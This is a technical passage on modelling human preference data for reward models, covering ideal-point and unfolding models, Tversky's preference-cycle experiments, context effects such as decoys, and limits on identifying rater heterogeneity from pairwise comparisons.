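Let A, B and C be the short, medium and long responses. Raters with single-peaked preferences never rank B last, so the only ones who prefer A to B have the ranking A, B, C, and they also prefer A to C. If a majority prefers A to B, a majority therefore prefers A to C, which rules out the cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A. Swapping A and C in the argument rules out the opposite cycle. On the circle, each response is ranked last by one of the three raters. Whichever response is placed in the middle of a line, one rater ranks it last, so the three raters cannot all be single-peaked.

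If raters prefer whichever option is closer to their ideal point, as in Coombs's model, the majority of an odd number of raters agrees with the median rater on every pair. The median rater is the one in the middle when raters are ordered by ideal point. If this rater is on A's side of the midpoint between A and B, so is everyone further in that direction, and together they form a majority that prefers A. Van Blokland-Vogelesang (1993), in *Unimodal Social Preference Curves in Unidimensional Unfolding*, credits this result to Coombs and Goodman. Black and Arrow had shown a weaker result, that the median rater's first choice is also the group's, which requires only single-peaked preferences.

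For example, suppose five raters have ideal lengths of 80, 120, 200, 260 and 500 words. The median is 200, and the majority ranking of the original four responses is the same as the median rater's ranking, B, C, A, D. Averaging the raters' scores would put the ideal at the mean, 232 words, and rank the responses C, B, A, D. The rater whose ideal is 500 words moves the mean past the midpoint between B and C but does not move the median.

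These results assume that each rater always chooses the nearer response. If raters make logistic errors, their pooled preferences can form a cycle even when all responses and ideals lie on a line. Suppose A, B and C are 600, 650 and 800 words long, and 60% of raters have an ideal of 750 words while 40% have an ideal of 100. With length again in hundreds of words, the logistic formula gives pooled preferences of 53% for A over B, 59% for B over C and 53% for C over A.

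Most raters in this example want the longest response, but they find the neighbouring pairs hard to separate and choose the shorter response 22% of the time for A and B and 32% for B and C. The raters who want 100 words almost always choose the shorter response, which gives it the majority in both pairs. Between C and A, the larger group chooses the shorter response only 12% of the time, so the longer one wins. A cycle in the pooled choices therefore does not prove that raters differ along more than one dimension.

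### An ideal point that wanders

De Soete, Carroll and DeSarbo (1986), in *The wandering ideal point model*, make the ideal point random. In the standard version, the model draws a new ideal point for each comparison from a normal distribution with mean μ and a variance of 1 in every direction. The rater picks whichever response is nearer to that point.

The probability follows from the algebra above. The rater picks A when

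θ·(a − b) > ½( ‖a‖² − ‖b‖² )

Since θ is normal, the left side is normal too, with mean μ·(a − b) and standard deviation ‖a − b‖, the distance between the two responses. Hence

P(A over B) = Φ( ( u(A) − u(B) ) / ‖a − b‖ ), where u(y) = μ·y − ½‖y‖²

and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The score u(y) is highest for responses near the mean ideal point. The new element is the division by the distance between the responses. For a given gap in score, the choice is closer to 50-50 when the two responses are further apart.

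Carroll and De Soete use a choice of holidays to explain why real choices can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Someone who is indifferent between Hawaii and Acapulco will always take Hawaii plus a dollar over Hawaii alone. Strong stochastic transitivity requires them to also choose Hawaii plus a dollar over Acapulco every time, though a dollar would hardly affect that decision.

Something similar happens with response length. Suppose a rater's ideal varies around 400 words with a standard deviation of 100.

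| Pair | The rater picks the first if the ideal is | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 550 words against 600 | Below 575 | 96% |
| 600 words against 200 | Above 400 | 50% |
| 550 words against 200 | Above 375 | 60% |

Strong stochastic transitivity fails because it requires at least 96% in the last row, but the moderate form, which requires more than 50%, holds. Carroll and De Soete consider several dimensions almost necessary for this pattern, but one dimension is enough here.

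A rater's most frequent choices still form a ranking, possibly with ties, so they cannot form a cycle. A beats B more than half the time exactly when u(A) is greater than u(B), and dividing by a positive distance doesn't change which score is higher. However, a rater whose ideal point varies may contradict an earlier choice, and single judgements may form cycles by chance.

The same formula describes a population of error-free raters whose fixed ideal points are normally distributed. Pooled majorities then have no cycles in any number of dimensions, because more than half of the raters are on the same side as the mean of the boundary between any two responses. Any distribution that is symmetric about a centre also prevents cycles. The three raters on the circle lack this symmetry, but adding three more directly opposite them, at 210, 330 and 90 degrees, turns every pair of responses into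 a 3-3 tie. Pooled cycles therefore depend on how raters are distributed as well as on how many dimensions they differ in.

Pooled percentages cannot show whether one rater's ideal moves or different raters have different ideals. Asking the same rater to compare the same pair again can help, since a rater with a fixed ideal and no errors repeats the choice, while a rater whose ideal moves sometimes changes it. The model can also include both kinds of variation by giving each rater's ideal a separate mean. Pooled cycles then become possible again in two or more dimensions, for example if the ideals of the three raters on the circle each move slightly. They remain impossible on a line, because the median argument applies to the ideal points that the model draws for each comparison.

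Carroll and De Soete tested the model on choices that Rumelhart and Greeno published in 1971. In that study, 234 undergraduates compared nine celebrities in all possible pairs and said which celebrity in each pair they would rather interview for 15 minutes. A two-dimensional wandering ideal point model fitted the pooled choices better than a wandering vector model, in which the rater's weights vary at random. Thurstone's single-score model fitted poorly. One dimension of the ideal point model separated politicians from entertainers. The other separated film stars from athletes, though all the film stars were women and all the athletes were men. The mean ideal point lay near the politicians, and Lyndon Johnson was the favourite.

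The two-dimensional model has 17 free parameters for 36 percentages, while the single score has 8, so it was bound to fit somewhat better. However, the researchers used significance tests to choose between models. Their results describe the students as a group and do not show that any one student's ideal moved. Recovering positions can also be difficult. Busing describes decades of work on the problem of solutions that fit well but cluster the points so tightly that nobody can interpret them.

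### Moderate utility

The wandering ideal point belongs to a wider class of models. In a "moderate utility" model, the probability of choosing A over B is

F( ( u(A) − u(B) ) / d(A, B) )

Here u gives each option a score, d measures how different two options are, and F is any increasing curve with F(−z) = 1 − F(z). The measure d must be a distance, so it must satisfy the triangle inequality, under which going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) proves that choice probabilities fit some model of this class exactly when they satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. Si's account of hard comparisons also divides a difference in value by a property of the pair.

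One direction of the proof is short. Let m be the smaller of the two ratios for A over B and B over C, and suppose neither ratio is negative. Then

u(A) − u(B) ≥ m · d(A, B)

u(B) − u(C) ≥ m · d(B, C)

Adding these lines gives u(A) − u(C) ≥ m · ( d(A, B) + d(B, C) ). By the triangle inequality, the right side is at least m · d(A, C). The ratio for A over C is therefore at least m, so the probability that A beats C is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities. A further argument shows that it equals the smaller one only if all three are the same. Conversely, He and Natenzon show how to construct scores and distances that reproduce any moderately transitive probabilities. If d need not obey the triangle inequality, the model can fit any probabilities that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

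The triangle inequality makes the model much more informative. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, weak stochastic transitivity allows A to beat C as little as 51% of the time, while the moderate form requires at least 95%. He and Natenzon also count the ways the choice probabilities for different pairs can be ordered by size. The moderate form allows less than a quarter of the orders that the weak form allows with four options, and less than a seventeenth with five.

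In an experiment by Tversky and Russo (1969), prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. Participants picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle of similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one of a different shape. They split evenly between the two equal rectangles. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity but satisfy the moderate form. Because the task had a right answer, differences in taste are unlikely to explain the violation.

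Failures of this kind also reveal which options are alike. In the snack experiment, KitKat beat M&M's more often than it beat Fruit Snacks, although M&M's also beat Fruit Snacks. Another result from He and Natenzon implies that any moderate utility model that fits these choices must place KitKat closer to M&M's than to Fruit Snacks. The percentages imply this even though nobody asked participants which snacks were similar.

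Many different sets of scores and distances can fit the same choices among a few options, and moderate transitivity alone is too weak an assumption to estimate the probabilities meaningfully. Ideal-point models add structure by deriving both the scores and the distances from one set of positions. He and Natenzon list one such model, published by Coombs, Greenberg and Zinnes in 1961, as a special case of moderate utility. Moderate utility models cannot represent the Condorcet cycle, because it violates even weak stochastic transitivity.

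None of these models can represent a preference that reverses when another option appears on the screen, unless that option moves the rater's ideal point or changes how the rater sees the responses. The table shows which other departures from Bradley-Terry each model can represent.

| Model | Raters with different rankings | Failure of strong stochastic transitivity | Cycle in the pooled majority | Cycle in one rater's most frequent choices |
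|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed ideal point for everyone, logistic choices | No | No | No | No |
| Fixed ideal point per rater, on a line | Yes | In pooled choices | Only with errors such as logistic ones | No |
| Fixed ideal point per rater, two or more dimensions | Yes | In pooled choices | Yes | No |
| Wandering ideal point, one mean for everyone | Yes, if the spread represents different raters | Yes | No | No |
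| Wandering ideal point, separate mean per rater | Yes | Yes | In two or more dimensions | No |
| Moderate utility, fitted to pooled choices | Yes, if pooled majorities have no cycle | Yes, if the moderate form holds | No | No |

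## Laboratory evidence on intransitive and context-dependent choice

No ideal-point model allows a cycle in one rater's most frequent choices. Whether that is a defect depends on how often people's choices form such cycles, which psychologists have disputed for decades.

### Tversky's gambles and applicants

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce cyclic preferences. He offered Harvard undergraduates five gambles on cards. Each card showed the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc.

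| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

On these cards, small differences in prize are easier to judge than small differences in the chance of winning. Tversky expected some students to ignore the difference in chance between neighbours, such as a and b, and take the larger prize, but to notice the difference between a and e and take the better chance. Choosing this way produces a cycle somewhere in the list.

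In a screening session, 18 students chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and between a and e. Only the eight who showed the expected pattern went on to the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, they judged all ten pairs 20 times each, mixed with other gambles so that they would not remember their answers. Six of the eight had cycles in their most frequent choices, and five of these were statistically significant by Tversky's test. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%.

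Another student explained afterwards that he chose the higher prize when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When Tversky asked whether this might make his choices intransitive, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

The cycles depended on how far apart the gambles were in probability and prize. In a single session with 36 other students, 13 showed the expected pattern with the original gambles, 6 when Tversky doubled the gaps in probability, and 8 when he narrowed the gaps in prize.

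In his second experiment, another 36 students chose which college applicants to admit after seeing each applicant's percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Applicants with higher intellectual ability had lower ranks on the other two criteria. The students were told that intellectual ability would matter most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which was close to an invitation to ignore small differences.

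Fifteen students passed the screening. For each student, Tversky estimated how large a gap in intellectual ability had to be to decide the choice, then built new profiles in which adjacent profiles differed by less than that. In the new choices, 30.7% of triples formed cycles, compared with the 19.9% he expected from the best-fitting transitive probabilities.

Tversky designed the options in both experiments to produce cycles and selected participants who seemed prone to them. He wanted to know whether reliable cycles could occur at all, so his results do not show how common they are.

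### Two rules that produce cycles

Tversky designed the gambles around a rule known as a lexicographic semiorder. Applied to two responses, it has two steps:

1. Compare the responses on the main criterion. If the difference is larger than some threshold, choose the better one.
2. Otherwise, ignore the main criterion and choose the response that is better on the second criterion.

Suppose a rater compares responses on accuracy first, but decides by tone when accuracy differs by 1 point or less. Response X scores 2 for accuracy and 6 for tone, Y scores 3 and 4, and Z scores 4 and 2. The rater chooses X over Y and Y over Z because of tone, but Z over X because of accuracy.

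Ignoring small differences on the main criterion is reasonable when scores on it are unreliable, but these differences can add up. Tversky describes a car buyer who accepts one optional extra after another, each for a seemingly negligible sum, until the price rises from $2,089 to $2,593. The buyer may then prefer the basic car. Similarly, a rater could approve of each sentence added to a response but prefer the original to the final version.

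The other rule, the additive-difference model, does not require people to ignore anything. The rater compares the responses on each criterion, turns each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results. The rater prefers A to B when

φ₁( u₁(A) − u₁(B) ) + … + φₙ( uₙ(A) − uₙ(B) ) > 0

Here uᵢ(A) is the value of A on criterion i, and φᵢ is an increasing, continuous function that gives the weight of a difference on that criterion. A deficit counts against a response as much as an equal lead counts for it, so φᵢ(−d) = −φᵢ(d). The lexicographic semiorder is a limiting case, in which φ for the main criterion is flat near zero and then jumps.

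Tversky proved when this rule gives transitive choices:

- With one criterion, choices are always transitive.
- With two criteria, they are transitive exactly when both use the same function up to a change of units, so that φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive t.
- With three or more criteria, they are transitive exactly when every φ is a straight line.

If every φ is a straight line, the rule is a weighted sum, and each response has a single score. If there are three or more criteria and any φ is not a straight line, some of the possible responses must form a cycle.

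The responses A (3, 1, 2), B (2, 3, 1) and C (1, 2, 3), scored on accuracy, tone and brevity, show why. Their differences are:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Tone | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| B minus C | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| C minus A | −2 | +1 | +1 |

Every row has two leads of 1 point and one deficit of 2 points, so every total is 2φ(1) − φ(2) if the rater uses the same φ for all three criteria.

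| How the rater weighs a difference | Total in each row | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its size | 2 − 2 = 0 | All three tie |
| Every lead counts the same (counting wins) | 2 − 1 = 1 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| By its square root | 2 − 1.41 = 0.59 | The same cycle |
| By its square | 2 − 4 = −2 | The opposite cycle |

The choices of the raters who use square roots or squares also form cycles, even though these raters, unlike the one who counts wins, consider the size of every difference. With a logistic curve, the square-root rater would choose A over B 64% of the time, and would choose B over C and C over A equally often.

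The cycle remains even if the rater gives some criteria more weight when counting wins, as long as every criterion has less than half the total weight.

Counting wins on three criteria is the same calculation as a majority vote among three raters. If the criteria rank the responses independently and at random, 1 triple in 18 will form a cycle. Cycles are rarer when the criteria tend to agree.

Tversky also considered a version in which the probability of choosing A rises with the total. With three or more criteria, a rater who follows this version either satisfies strong stochastic transitivity for all possible responses or has a cycle somewhere among them. Moderate utility models, however, can violate strong stochastic transitivity without allowing cycles.

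Tversky expected people to score options separately when they see one option at a time, and to compare the differences between options when they see one criterion at a time. *Holistic versus analytical processing preference transitivity* reports some support from four experiments on product choice. Participants chose more transitively after thinking about three people who would like each product than after thinking about three of its features. A form that makes raters compare responses criterion by criterion might therefore produce more cycles, though these experiments did not involve written responses.

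### Cycles or changes of mind?

In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's significance test. Transitivity requires certain probabilities to be at least one half, and the usual chi-squared distribution is wrong for testing such inequalities. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) reports that only one of Tversky's cycles remained significant under the correct distribution. It also reports more than 600 citations of Tversky over 20 years but fewer than 25 of the correction. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) used more accurate methods and found significant violations for three of the eight students.

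Regenwetter and colleagues also argue that even a real cycle in someone's most frequent choices does not prove that the person ever had intransitive preferences. They imagine a professor who always meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days. Over many weeks, her choices form a cycle in which she prefers each place to the next two-thirds of the time, though her ranking is consistent within each day. A rater who attends to accuracy on some occasions, tone on others and brevity on the rest could produce the same cycle.

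In their model, a person has a complete ranking at every moment but may have a different one the next time. A wandering ideal point is a special case. The model allows some cycles but requires

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For example, if someone prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, both preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, the person also prefers A to C. The requirement therefore means that the three percentages around a cycle can average at most two thirds. The professor's cycle is exactly at this limit, and a cycle of three 70% majorities would exceed it. With up to five options, choices fit the model if and only if every set of three meets this requirement.

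Six of Tversky's eight students broke the condition at least once, but only one did so to a statistically significant degree. One student chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time, so the model requires a over e at least 30% of the time. The student chose a over e 15% of the time, but with 20 choices per pair, chance could explain the gap.

Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened students. It used Tversky's gambles with updated prizes, a set with equal average winnings, and a set with gift certificates as prizes. Of the 54 sets of choices, two broke the condition significantly, and both came from the same student. They also reanalysed 107 datasets that pooled choices across people, and found significant violations in four. Both rates are below the 5% false-alarm rate that the test allows.

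Most of the choices are compatible with transitive preferences, but weak cycles could have gone undetected. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test would detect 77% of violations drawn at random from all the patterns the model rules out. Violations close to the model's limits would be harder to detect.

They also criticize experiments that force people to choose. Someone who is indifferent between several options will choose each option in a pair about half the time, and small samples of such choices often contain majority cycles. The same problem arises when raters must pick one of two equally good responses.

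The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has challenged both sides. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, pointed out that Tversky's analysis did not allow participants to have different true preference orders. According to *Risky decision making*, their study was one of several that failed to replicate Tversky's pattern. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests of lexicographic semiorders and found that few people's choices fitted any version of the rule.

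Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, also objects to the assumption that people draw a new ranking for every choice. If someone keeps one ranking for a whole session and changes it before the next, the overall percentages can form a cycle even though no session contains one. Researchers can check for this from the pattern of choices within each session, but not from the percentages alone.

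Other analyses find more evidence of cycles. *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways* (Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014) compared transitive models with a model that allows any choice probabilities. Ranyard and colleagues report that the comparison gave strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's eight students, and against the model of changing rankings for three. Across four later studies with similar gambles, the evidence was strong against weak stochastic transitivity for over 20% of participants, and against changing rankings for about a quarter. One of the four is the lottery study in which Brown and colleagues found support for intransitivity in 7 of 30 participants.

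Ranyard and colleagues then asked which rule best explains the cycles. In their simplified additive-difference model, the log-odds of choosing the larger prize change by a fixed amount with each step between two gambles in the list. For the student above, their fit gives log-odds of about 2.52 − 0.98d, where d is the number of steps.

| Steps apart | Student's choices of the larger prize (average) | Model |
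|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% |

Two parameters describe all ten pairs well, and the model implies a cycle because the preference switches between two and three steps. Ranyard and colleagues compared this model with one that switches abruptly at a threshold, as a lexicographic semiorder does. A model that implies cycles fitted best for two thirds of the participants for whom they could make predictions. The gradual model fitted significantly better than the threshold model for about 20% of all participants. This agrees with Birnbaum's evidence against lexicographic semiorders and suggests that some people whose choices form cycles weigh all the differences instead of ignoring small ones.

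*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to test whether cycles in people's choices come from noise. People are usually slower and less consistent when a decision is close, so cycles caused by noise should include some slow choices. In two lottery datasets, participants' most frequent choices formed cycles in 21% and 15% of the possible cases. In 54% of the cycles in the first dataset and 90% in the second, every choice was faster than the participant's median.

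Their formal test is stricter. They infer that a person prefers x to y only if, for every time limit, the person chose x within that limit at least as often as y. One participant with a cycle of 65%, 90% and 60% passed the test on all three pairs, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues classify the cycle as genuine. Another participant, with a cycle of 55%, 80% and 60%, did not pass on all three. Only the first cycle exceeds the two-thirds average that changing rankings allow.

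Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no combination of transitive preferences and noise can explain the cycles that pass the test. This conclusion depends on people choosing faster when their preference is stronger. For example, a person might move between the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Whenever they go against their own majority choice, they are choosing between the first and last options in their current ranking. Their preference should then be strong and their choice fast, so the test would correctly find no genuine cycle. If they answered equally fast every time, the test would mistakenly report one.

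Together, the lottery studies suggest that a minority of people have genuine preference cycles when the options are designed to produce them. The studies do not show how often raters have cycles when comparing ordinary responses.

### When a third option changes the choice

A preference between two options can also change depending on which other options are available. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2018), in *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions*, list three main context effects from research on consumer choice and trace them to Huber and Puto (1983), Simonson (1989) and Tversky (1972).

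| Effect | Added option | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction, or decoy | One that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B | A gains on B |
| Compromise | An extreme one that leaves B in the middle | B gains on A |
| Similarity | One that closely resembles A | A loses to B |

Suppose response A is accurate but long, and response B is short but less accurate. Adding a third response that is slightly longer and slightly less accurate than A could make A look better, which would be an attraction effect.

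*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects by splitting an option's score into parts. One part depends only on the option itself, another on each of the other options present, and the rest on pairs or larger groups of those options. A decoy adds to A's score, and a similar option subtracts from it. The compromise effect needs a part that depends on both extremes together, because neither alone puts B in the middle.

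The similarity effect can arise from a mixture of people with fixed preferences, as in the example of "dog", "cat" and "feline", but a strong attraction effect implies that some individuals' rankings depend on the options shown. If rankings did not depend on the options, anyone who ranked A first among A, B and the decoy would also rank A first without the decoy, so adding the decoy could never increase the share of people who choose A. The same holds for how often one person who moves between rankings chooses A.

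Fixed ideal points on a line predict the opposite of a compromise effect. Suppose raters choose between responses of 150 and 300 words, and a developer adds one of 600 words. Everyone who preferred 150 words has an ideal below 225, so none will switch to 600. The new response can take choices only from the 300-word response, which is now in the middle. The middle response could gain on the short one only if the new option changed the raters' ideal points or how they see the responses.

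Later researchers often failed to reproduce the attraction effect when they used pictures or realistic products instead of options described by numbers. Its strength with long written responses is therefore uncertain.

None of the three effects can appear when raters only see two responses at a time, because each is a change in the preference between two options after a third is added. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) defines choice as context-dependent when someone chooses x but not y from one set, and y but not x from another set that contains both. The two sets must differ, so at least one of them has three or more options.

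Cycles from thresholds or additive differences can occur even when raters see only two responses at a time, and so can effects of question wording. A rater who judges several pairs for the same prompt may remember an earlier response, which could act as a third option.

Data from pairs alone also cannot reveal how a third option would affect a choice. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, study a model in which each option on the screen raises or lowers the scores of the others. If u(A, B) is the effect of B's presence on A's score, then with only two responses on the screen

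P(A over B) = σ( u(A, B) − u(B, A) )

The difference between the two effects can take any value for each pair, so the model can fit any pairwise percentages, including cycles. For pairs, it is a skew-symmetric model, which scores pairs instead of single responses. Pairwise data determine only this difference, but choices among three or more options depend on each effect separately. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size cannot identify all the effects, whatever the size.

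Choices from all sets of two different sizes are enough to identify the model's parameters, provided that at least one size is neither two nor the total number of options. Fitting it still takes a lot of data. For nine responses it has 71 free parameters, compared with 8 for a model that gives each response a single score and 1,793 for one that allows every possible context effect.

Seshadri and colleagues found strong evidence in two widely used choice datasets, SFWork and SFShop, that the relative popularity of two options depends on which other options are available. However, differences between people could also explain this pattern. A clearer test would be to have the same rater compare the same two responses with and without a third.

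All three effects can occur when raters rank a list, as OpenAI's raters did. Splitting the ranking into pairs does not remove any influence the other responses had on the order, but a scalar reward model trained on those pairs treats each preference as if the rater had seen only two responses.

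## Fitting unfolding models to rankings and comparisons

Most of the choices in the lottery experiments are compatible with transitive preferences, so they don't rule out models in which every rater has an ideal point. To use such a model, a researcher has to estimate the raters' ideal points from their choices, and often the positions of the responses as well.

### Known and unknown response positions

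External unfolding starts with known positions for the responses and estimates only the raters' positions, while internal unfolding estimates both. The response positions for external unfolding can come from text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from text.

The external problem is easy if raters choose by the logistic formula. Because a and b are known, the preference score, 2θ·(a − b) − (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²), is linear in the unknown ideal point θ. Finding θ is therefore an ordinary logistic regression with one coefficient per dimension, and the search cannot get stuck at a false minimum.

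In the internal problem, the unknown θ multiplies the unknown a − b, and false minima are possible. Chen and colleagues hold the items still and move each person to make the observed answers more likely, then hold the people still and move the items, alternating between the two. They run this search from ten random starting points and keep the best result. They also limit how far any point can be from the origin, because otherwise the point for a rater who always picked the longer response could move off to infinity. They wrote the method for agree-or-disagree answers, but it extends to comparisons.

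Distances in an embedding reflect similarity of meaning or wording, which may not be what raters care about, so a developer can let training adjust the function that turns text into positions. This brings back some of the difficulty of internal unfolding, but it involves far fewer unknowns than fitting a separate position for every response.

### Stress, and maps that collapse

The older approach works on rankings and uses least squares. It looks for positions that minimize the "stress", the average over raters i and responses j of

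( t_ij − ‖θ_i − y_j‖ )²

where y_j is the position of response j and t_ij is a target for its distance from rater i. A ranking gives only the order of the distances, so the program chooses the targets too, under the rule that a response lower in the rater's ranking never gets a smaller target. It alternates between improving the positions and improving the targets.

The "raters" can be anything that produces rankings. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) unfolded 288 rankings of 13 survival prediction methods, where each ranking came from a different way of analysing the same benchmark. Rankings based on two different performance measures formed separate clusters on the map, so the choice of measure strongly affected which methods ranked highest.

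The collapse happens because the program is free to choose the targets. Suppose a rater ranks four responses B, C, A, D. The targets must not decrease along this list, so the program can set all four to 1. If it does the same for every other rater, it can put all the responses at one point and all the raters 1 unit away. Every distance then equals its target, and the stress is zero whatever rankings the raters gave.

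Busing proves that such a perfect but empty solution exists exactly when the program may add a constant to the targets. Ordinal methods always allow this, as do methods that treat the data as ratings with an arbitrary zero. Giving some distances less weight does not help, because every mismatch is already zero. In one of Busing's examples, beer drinkers rated nine breweries on 26 attributes. A method that relied on such weights put all the breweries at one point, with the attributes on a circle around them. The stress was 0.000, but the rank correlation between the fitted distances and the data was 0.011.

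In 1969, Kruskal and Carroll tried to fix the problem by dividing the squared mismatch by the variance of the distances. This ratio is 0/0 for a completely flat map. They thought the method might work on real data, "even though we do not have such examples". De Leeuw later showed that the ratio can stay low arbitrarily close to a flat map, where the program in effect fits a vector model instead of distances.

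In 2005, Busing, Groenen and Heiser published a penalty that works much better. Their program minimizes

(mean squared mismatch)^λ × average over raters of (1 + ω/v²)

where v is the coefficient of variation of a rater's targets, meaning their standard deviation divided by their mean. The settings λ and ω control the strength of the penalty, and Busing recommends 0.5 for both as a default. If v is 0.5, the penalty factor is 3. If the targets are nearly equal and v is 0.05, it is 201. The variance alone is a weaker safeguard because adding a constant to every target leaves it unchanged, whereas the coefficient of variation falls.

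The exponent λ matters as much as the penalty. Near a flat map, the variation in the targets and the mismatch can shrink together. If both fall to a tenth of their values, the squared mismatch falls to a hundredth and the penalty rises about a hundredfold. With λ = 1, these changes cancel, so nothing pushes the program away from the flat map. With λ = 0.5, the mismatch factor falls only to a tenth, so the total rises about tenfold as the map flattens.

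Busing tested the penalty on rankings of 15 breakfast items by 21 business students and their wives. An older program, KYST, placed 15 of the 42 people at almost the same distance from every item. The penalized program had higher stress (0.56 against 0.40), but its distances matched the rankings better (an average rank correlation of 0.80 against 0.62), so low stress is a poor reason to trust an unfolding solution. The penalized program's map separated soft from hard breads in one direction and fattening from nonfat items in the other.

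The penalty still needs tuning. In simulations with noisy data, weak penalties allowed the maps to collapse, while very strong penalties pushed the targets towards equal steps, where the gap between first and second place equals the gap between second and third.

### What choices can reveal about positions

Even a solution that avoids collapse has no natural axes, because rotating, reflecting or shifting all the points together leaves every distance unchanged. A researcher who labels one direction "formality" is therefore interpreting the map. Enlarging the map doesn't change any ranking, so rankings alone can't fix its scale. A model of choices with logistic errors does fix the scale, because doubling every distance would make the predicted choices more consistent.

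With few points, more than one map may fit even exact distances between raters and responses. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one person is 1 unit from item A and 3 from item B, another is 2 from each, and a third is 3 from A and 1 from B. The items could be 4 units apart with everyone on the line between them, or 3 units apart with everyone off the line. Directly comparing the items with each other, or the people with each other, could show which map is right, but unfolding data don't include those comparisons.

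Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that this ambiguity disappears in the limit. For external unfolding, suppose a rater gives a complete, error-free ranking of a growing set of responses. If the responses eventually fill some region, however small, only one ideal point fits, even if the region does not contain the rater. The proof requires at least two dimensions. On a line the result can fail. For example, raters who want 700 and 7,000 words rank any set of responses under 600 words identically. For internal unfolding, they prove that the whole map is unique up to rotation, reflection, shift and scale when raters and responses fill overlapping regions in a suitable way.

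These theorems do not cover missing or mistaken comparisons. They also do not establish how fast the error shrinks, and Arias-Castro and colleagues see no clear way to derive a rate for internal unfolding.

Chen and colleagues allow for errors and missing answers. They prove that their likelihood method recovers the map as the numbers of people and items grow, even if the researcher allows more dimensions than the data need. In simulations, they scattered people and items over a disc of radius 1. When 4,000 people answered 200 questions each, the average squared errors for people and items added up to 0.016, so a typical person was misplaced by at most about an eighth of the radius. With 20,000 people and 1,000 questions each, the total was 0.0032.

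### When comparisons hide the mixture of raters

Many preference datasets do not record who made each comparison. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that it can then be impossible to learn what kinds of rater exist, and in what proportions, even with infinitely many raters.

Suppose that responses have known features, that each rater has a personal weight for every feature, and that raters choose by the logistic formula. Each rater makes one comparison. If half the raters have weights β and the other half have the opposite weights, −β, then the two halves' probabilities for any pair add up to 1, and the pooled probability is 50%. This is true whether β is large or zero, so raters with strongly opposed tastes look the same as raters with no preference at all.

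A choice among three responses can tell these cases apart. Suppose the responses are short, medium and long, half the raters like length and half dislike it, and each step in length changes a response's score by 2 points. The standard formula for choices from lists gives:

| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed tastes | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| No preferences | 33% | 33% | 33% |

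Chidambaram and colleagues cite a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues, under which one choice among three options per rater identifies the full distribution of weights. The theorem requires infinitely many raters, sufficiently varied responses and mild technical conditions. It also assumes that each rater follows the logistic formula for lists. If a third option changes how raters see the other two, as in the attraction and compromise effects, the change may show up as a false difference between raters.

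Chidambaram and colleagues also state their negative result for any finite number of comparisons per rater, but their counterexample works only for one comparison per rater. Suppose half the raters prefer one item in a pair, half prefer the other, and each rater chooses their favourite 73% of the time. A rater who judges the pair twice will then give the same answer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater with no preference. Recording which answers came from the same person is therefore another way to reveal opposed tastes.

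The counterexample also does not apply to ideal-point models when the responses' positions are known. In one dimension, if raters make no errors and 30% prefer a 150-word response to a 300-word one, then 30% have ideals below the midpoint, 225 words. Pairs with other midpoints give the whole distribution of ideals, even if each rater makes only one comparison. In more dimensions, sufficiently varied pairs show what share of ideals lies on each side of every plane, which again determines the distribution. Logistic errors blur these shares. A researcher who knows the size of the errors can correct for this in principle, but doing so takes a lot of data.

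Ideal-point models avoid the problem because they give every rater the same weight on the squared-length coordinate, so no two raters can have exactly opposite weights. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without such a restriction, no method that minimizes an average loss over the data can reliably estimate how much preference scores vary between raters unless it has information about who the raters are.

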